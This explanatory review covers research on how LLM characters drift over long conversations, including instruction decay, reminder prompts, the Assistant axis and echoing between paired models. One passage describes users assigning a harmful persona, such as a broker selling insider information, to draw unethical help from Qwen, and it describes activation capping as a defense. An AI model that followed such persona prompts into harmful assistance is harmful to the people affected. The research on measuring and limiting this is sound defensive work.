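| One model per character | Hundreds or thousands of scenes | A training run and a stored model | Hard: retrain | Not trained | Repeats or invents events |
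| Shared role-play model | Dialogue from many characters | A description | Easy, but trained facts remain | Not trained | Right voice, missing facts |
| Reward for consistency | Simulated conversations and a judge | A profile | Easy: change the profile | Not tested | May resist justified change |
| PS² | Invented wrong solutions, plus real scores to match a level | A new value of p | Easy: change p | Overall level only | Cannot separate skills |
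| StudentSim | Many learners' records, plus 73 to 1,000 from one learner | A short training run | Hard: retrain | Learned from the records | May accept correction too readily |

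## How characters drift over long conversations

Many of the results so far come from single replies or short scenes, but a companion or a simulated patient may have to stay in character for hours. To detect drift, a researcher has to examine the character at several points in one conversation without disturbing the conversation.

### Asking the same questions again

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) interview a character before the conversation begins and at set points during it. They ask what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. Each later interview takes place in a separate copy of the conversation, so the questions cannot affect what the character says next.

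They then use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings should produce lists that point in similar directions. If A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding, then

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the first answer's embedding is (3, 4) and the later one's is (4, 3), both have magnitude 5, so the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the drift is 0.04.

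The formula counts every change in meaning, even when the story justifies it. A frightened patient who has just had good news should answer the question about stress differently, but this would raise the drift score. The formula also treats the first answer as the standard, so a shopkeeper who was supposed to be surly but was friendly throughout would score close to 0. The tester therefore has to compare the answers with the profile as well as with each other.

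An interview can also miss drift because, as with a personality questionnaire, a character's answers may not match its behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites earlier experiments in which characters gave stable answers to direct questions while the assigned behaviour faded from their ordinary conversation.

### Eight rounds with LLaMA-2

Luo and Laban adapted their method from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used instructions that a program could check. One of its 100 system prompts told the model always to reply in French. The test question asked what the model did in London as a tourist, and a program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

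In one experiment, two copies of the same model, each with its own instruction, talked to each other for eight rounds. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-70B followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on, and increasingly followed its partner's, which it had never received. For example, a model told to speak French could take on the joyful tone assigned to its partner.

LLaMA-2 is now a very old model, so the speed of its drift doesn't show how fast current models drift. But later researchers still cite Li and colleagues' explanation, which concerns attention. This mechanism gives each earlier token (piece of text) a weight when a model produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so new text can reduce the system prompt's share. If every token counted equally, a 200-token system prompt would have a 40% share in a 500-token conversation and a 5% share in a 4,000-token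 one.

Li and colleagues tracked this share in one attention unit of a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, where it instead stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. They call this decline attention decay. Their mathematical analysis, based on a simplified model, attributes the drops to the partner's messages, because these introduce text unlike what the model has been producing. Yue and colleagues suspected a similar cause when MathVC's characters forgot their sub-tasks as the topic changed.

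To counter the decay, Li and colleagues increased the system prompt's share directly. If the share is π, their method replaces it with

π′ = πᵏ

where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weights on all other text to make room. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. This helped LLaMA-2-70B follow its instructions, but stronger settings lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better late in the conversation, while increasing the share worked better early on.

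The improvement does not prove that attention decay caused the drift. Extra weight on an instruction could make a model follow it more closely regardless of why its effect had weakened. Li and colleagues say they observed only that decay and drift occurred together, and they measured the two in models of different sizes.

They also tried running the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerating the difference between the two. This worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones. Jun and colleagues' method for playing villains exaggerates a similar difference, so a developer should check whether its benefit lasts.

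### Reminders and their timing

Changing a model's attention requires access to its internals, and rewarding consistency, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, requires training. With a closed model, a developer can usually change only the text it receives. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, compares ways of changing that text on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B.

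Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The profile described the student as either often or sometimes easily distracted, restless and forgetful. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models read only those turns and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total score between 0 and 54.

The researchers tested three kinds of reminder:

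- The program repeats the whole profile.
- The program inserts a two-sentence note telling the model to remember its persona.
- Another model compares the student's latest symptom ratings with those from the first four turns, then writes a short instruction about what to show more or less of.

The program sent reminders either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. The researchers tried the specific instructions only with the second timing. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8, when reminders could begin to work.

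| Reminder | Timing | Score after 4 turns | Score after 28 turns | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Whole profile | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole profile | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short note | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short note | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the program detected drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. When the reminder was the whole profile or a short note, the program typically sent four or five instead of three. A developer can therefore skip the monitoring and repeat the profile at regular intervals, unless the monitor also helps write the reminder.

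The 87% figure excludes the start of the conversation. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points in total. About 8 of those points were lost before any reminder could have helped, and the other 12 were lost after turn 8, at about 2.4 points every four turns. Over the whole conversation, specific instructions reduced the fall from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%. Sending the first reminder earlier might help more than improving the later ones.

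The scoring also favoured the specific instructions, because the judges' 18 ratings both guided the instructions and measured the result. A critic-and-corrector loop has the same problem if it scores its own output. The method would also preserve any initial mismatch, because its target was the student's behaviour in the first four turns.

Some of the decline may be natural rather than drift. A student who has just told a friend about losing her homework has little reason to mention it again, and the judges could not see that she had mentioned it earlier. Comparing the simulated students with real students in conversations of the same length would show how much of the decline is natural.

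The reminders seem to wear off quickly. When the program repeated the profile on the fixed schedule, the score rose 0.8 points on average over four-turn stretches that followed a reminder and fell 5.2 points over the others. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast. The program removed each reminder after one reply, so leaving it in the conversation might make the effect last longer.

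### Language levels that converge

A character's skill level can drift as well as its personality. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) had four small open models play a Spanish tutor. In the system prompt, they instructed the tutor to keep its own grammar and vocabulary at the student's level, which was A1 (beginner), B1 (intermediate) or C1 (advanced) on the CEFR, a European scale of language ability. Each model held 30 nine-turn conversations at each level, with a copy of itself as the student.

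One measure was a Spanish readability score based on word and sentence length, with higher scores for easier text. The prompts affected this score, averaged over whole conversations. Compared with the tutors for beginners, the tutors for intermediate students scored 4 to 9 points lower, and the tutors for advanced students scored 12 to 17 points lower.

But at every level the tutors' language generally became harder as the conversation went on, and the differences between levels shrank. Messages also grew longer and more alike in length. So a beginner would have faced harder and harder Spanish, even though the instruction had not changed.

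Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan interpret this as a return to the models' unconstrained behaviour, but they did not measure that behaviour by testing a tutor with no assigned level. The student's prompt did not specify a level, so the "beginner" may have written fluent Spanish. A tutor that responds to a fluent student with harder language still fails to follow its instruction, but the failure is understandable.

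The study is also about a tutor simplifying its language, which is easier than imitating a pupil's ignorance. The closest evidence on pupils still comes from the test by Xu and colleagues, in which the earlier conversation made a simulated pupil more likely to show more knowledge of science than it should.

### The Assistant axis

If a character loses its assigned traits, the model still has to behave in some way, and the obvious candidate is the Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used them as follows:

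1. The model plays 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and answers the same 240 questions in each.
2. A judge model discards replies that do not fit the role.
3. The researchers average the activations for each role, and do the same for the model answering as itself.
4. They subtract the average of the roles from the average for the Assistant.

The result is a direction called the Assistant axis. A reply's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the Assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles are near the other.

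Pushing the activations away from the Assistant persona made the models take on roles more fully. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but after a push it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so this would be a crude way to keep a character's personality consistent.

Lu and colleagues then tested models with no assigned character in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with programming or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about whether AI is conscious.

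The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seemed to depend more on what the user had just said than on its previous position, although the user's messages also depended on the earlier conversation.

To stop the Assistant from drifting, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. If h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, then

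h′ = h + (τ − h·v)v when h·v is below τ

and h stays the same otherwise. If the minimum is 5 and a reply is at 3, the program adds 2 in the Assistant's direction. They applied this limit, called activation capping, in several layers of Qwen and Llama. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when users assigned the model a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Capping protects the Assistant's own manner, not that of other characters. A surly shopkeeper who turns helpful is drifting towards the Assistant, so the minimum that capping sets would push him further out of character. One conversation with Qwen shows this kind of drift. A user told it to play a broker who sells information for insider trading, and at first it did. Questions about the broker's background kept it far from the Assistant, but ordinary requests for advice and explanations brought it back. When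 the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts, although it had answered earlier unethical requests.

With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused such requests or suggested legal alternatives. A company deploying an assistant would want this, but a novelist would need a more convincing criminal. The same formula can set a maximum instead of a minimum, which might keep a character from becoming the Assistant. Lu and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments use a minimum.

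The case also suggests that asking the shopkeeper how to repair a lamp may be more likely to bring out the Assistant than asking about his childhood. A test of drift should therefore include both practical questions and questions about the character.

### The Assistant after hours of programming

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) also study how the Assistant loses its manner, this time in long programming sessions. They copied one session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked 23 models the same questions. For example, a model asked about its favourite programming language might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but might pick Python after the session.

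A judge rated from 0 to 3 how much each answer sounded like the Assistant. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after an equal length of meaningless filler. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower, while GPT-6's score hardly changed.

The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. Across 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points for one model, but five judges disagreed on whether scores went down or up. They agreed more on which models drifted most.

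Programming tools often compact a long session by replacing the older part with a summary. Across 169 compactions, drift changed by an average of only 0.03 points. There may have been little accumulated drift to remove, since drift was already present at the first checkpoint and did not build up afterwards.

Ding and colleagues brought nearly all the models back to the Assistant's manner by inserting a short exchange, which they call an anchor. The anchor stated that the model was an AI without preferences and showed how to answer with a single command. This practically supplied the answers to questions about preferences, so the test was easy to pass. On other tasks that required a strict output format, an exchange with the same structure but no reminder of identity worked just as well. The nearest equivalent for an assigned character is repeating the profile, which only slowed the decline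 in the ADHD study.

### Who is speaking?

When two models talk to each other, a character can also lose track of which lines are its own. A chat model receives a conversation with each message labelled as the user's or the assistant's, and it is trained to write the assistant's messages. If a program gives both models the same labelled conversation, the labels are wrong for one of them.

Luo and Laban give the example of a model playing a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning and is talking to another model about it. In its second message, the client asks its partner, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it tells the partner that it is there to listen. They call this echoing, because the character takes on its partner's role.

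One remedy, egocentric context projection, stores each message with the name of its speaker. Before a model replies, the program relabels that model's messages as SELF and the other model's as PARTNER, without changing the words or order of the messages.

Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations with the ordinary record, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the new labels. A judge model still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, but the reviewers rejected all of those reports. Two people who labelled the same 200 conversations agreed on 92% of them.

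The new labels had a smaller effect on answers to the interview questions, where drift scores fell by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. The smallest drop was not statistically significant. A character that stops saying its partner's lines can evidently still change how it describes itself.

Developers need this remedy mainly for simulations with two or more models, because the usual labels already suit a single character talking with a person. Wrong labels can't explain the drift in the French and Spanish experiments, because each model received the conversation from its own point of view.

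### What causes drift

Apart from mislabelled messages, the main candidates are distance from the instruction, imitation of the partner and the pull of the default Assistant.

*CONTEXTECHO* gives evidence that distance is not the only cause of drift, because filler text changed the Assistant's manner less than an equal length of real programming did. Real sessions on unrelated tasks had much the same effect as the original session, so the drift apparently depended on the text being a real conversation. This test concerned the Assistant, though, and nobody has yet reported the same comparison for an assigned character with a written profile.

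In the ADHD study, distance from the instruction seems to explain only part of the drift. Repeating the profile held the score steady for a short time, which suggests that having the instruction nearby helps. But the score in the final four turns was only half its starting value, even though the profile had been repeated immediately before them. Either something besides distance was weakening the character, or the student had run out of symptoms to talk about.

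If imitation is the cause, the character should change in different ways with different partners. The LLaMA-2 model that began to follow its partner's instruction is good evidence for this. Ko and Geiping (2026) provide more in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns and found that each settled into its own style. They then paired different models for debates of the same length and measured how far each moved from that style towards its partner's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

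The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the debate itself, and its partners began to do so more. The models therefore do imitate their partners, but how strongly depends on the model. They also changed in ways that did not bring them closer to their partner's style, so imitation does not explain all of the change.

In the same debates, copies of a model drifted to a characteristic style even when Ko and Geiping gave them no side to argue, which supports the idea that models are pulled toward a default. GPT models told to oppose a proposal also became more supportive of it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. However, Ko and Geiping measured general style and opinions in these debates and did not test whether a character with a full profile kept its personality.

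The broker's return to the Assistant is more direct evidence, but it comes from one conversation with one model. A pull towards the Assistant also can't explain why LLaMA-2 adopted its partner's instruction, or why models with no assigned character move away from the Assistant when users are distressed.

In many of these experiments, imitation and the pull of the Assistant would produce the same result. The friend in the ADHD study was attentive and stayed on the subject, so the student would seem less distractible whether it imitated the friend or turned into the Assistant. Li and colleagues repeated their test with a partner that had no instructions, to rule out the partner's instructions as the cause of the drift. But that partner was still an ordinary assistant the character could imitate.

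The evidence so far suggests that drift depends more on a conversation's content than on its length, and that both the conversation partner and the model's default Assistant persona contribute. To separate these causes, a researcher could give a surly shopkeeper character three histories of equal length, with a rude customer, a polite customer and filler text, and then have the same stranger ask him for directions after each. If the character imitates his partners, he should stay surly after the rude customer and soften after the polite one. If the Assistant persona is pulling him back, he should soften after both. If drift comes from distance from the character description, he should drift as much after the filler as after either customer.
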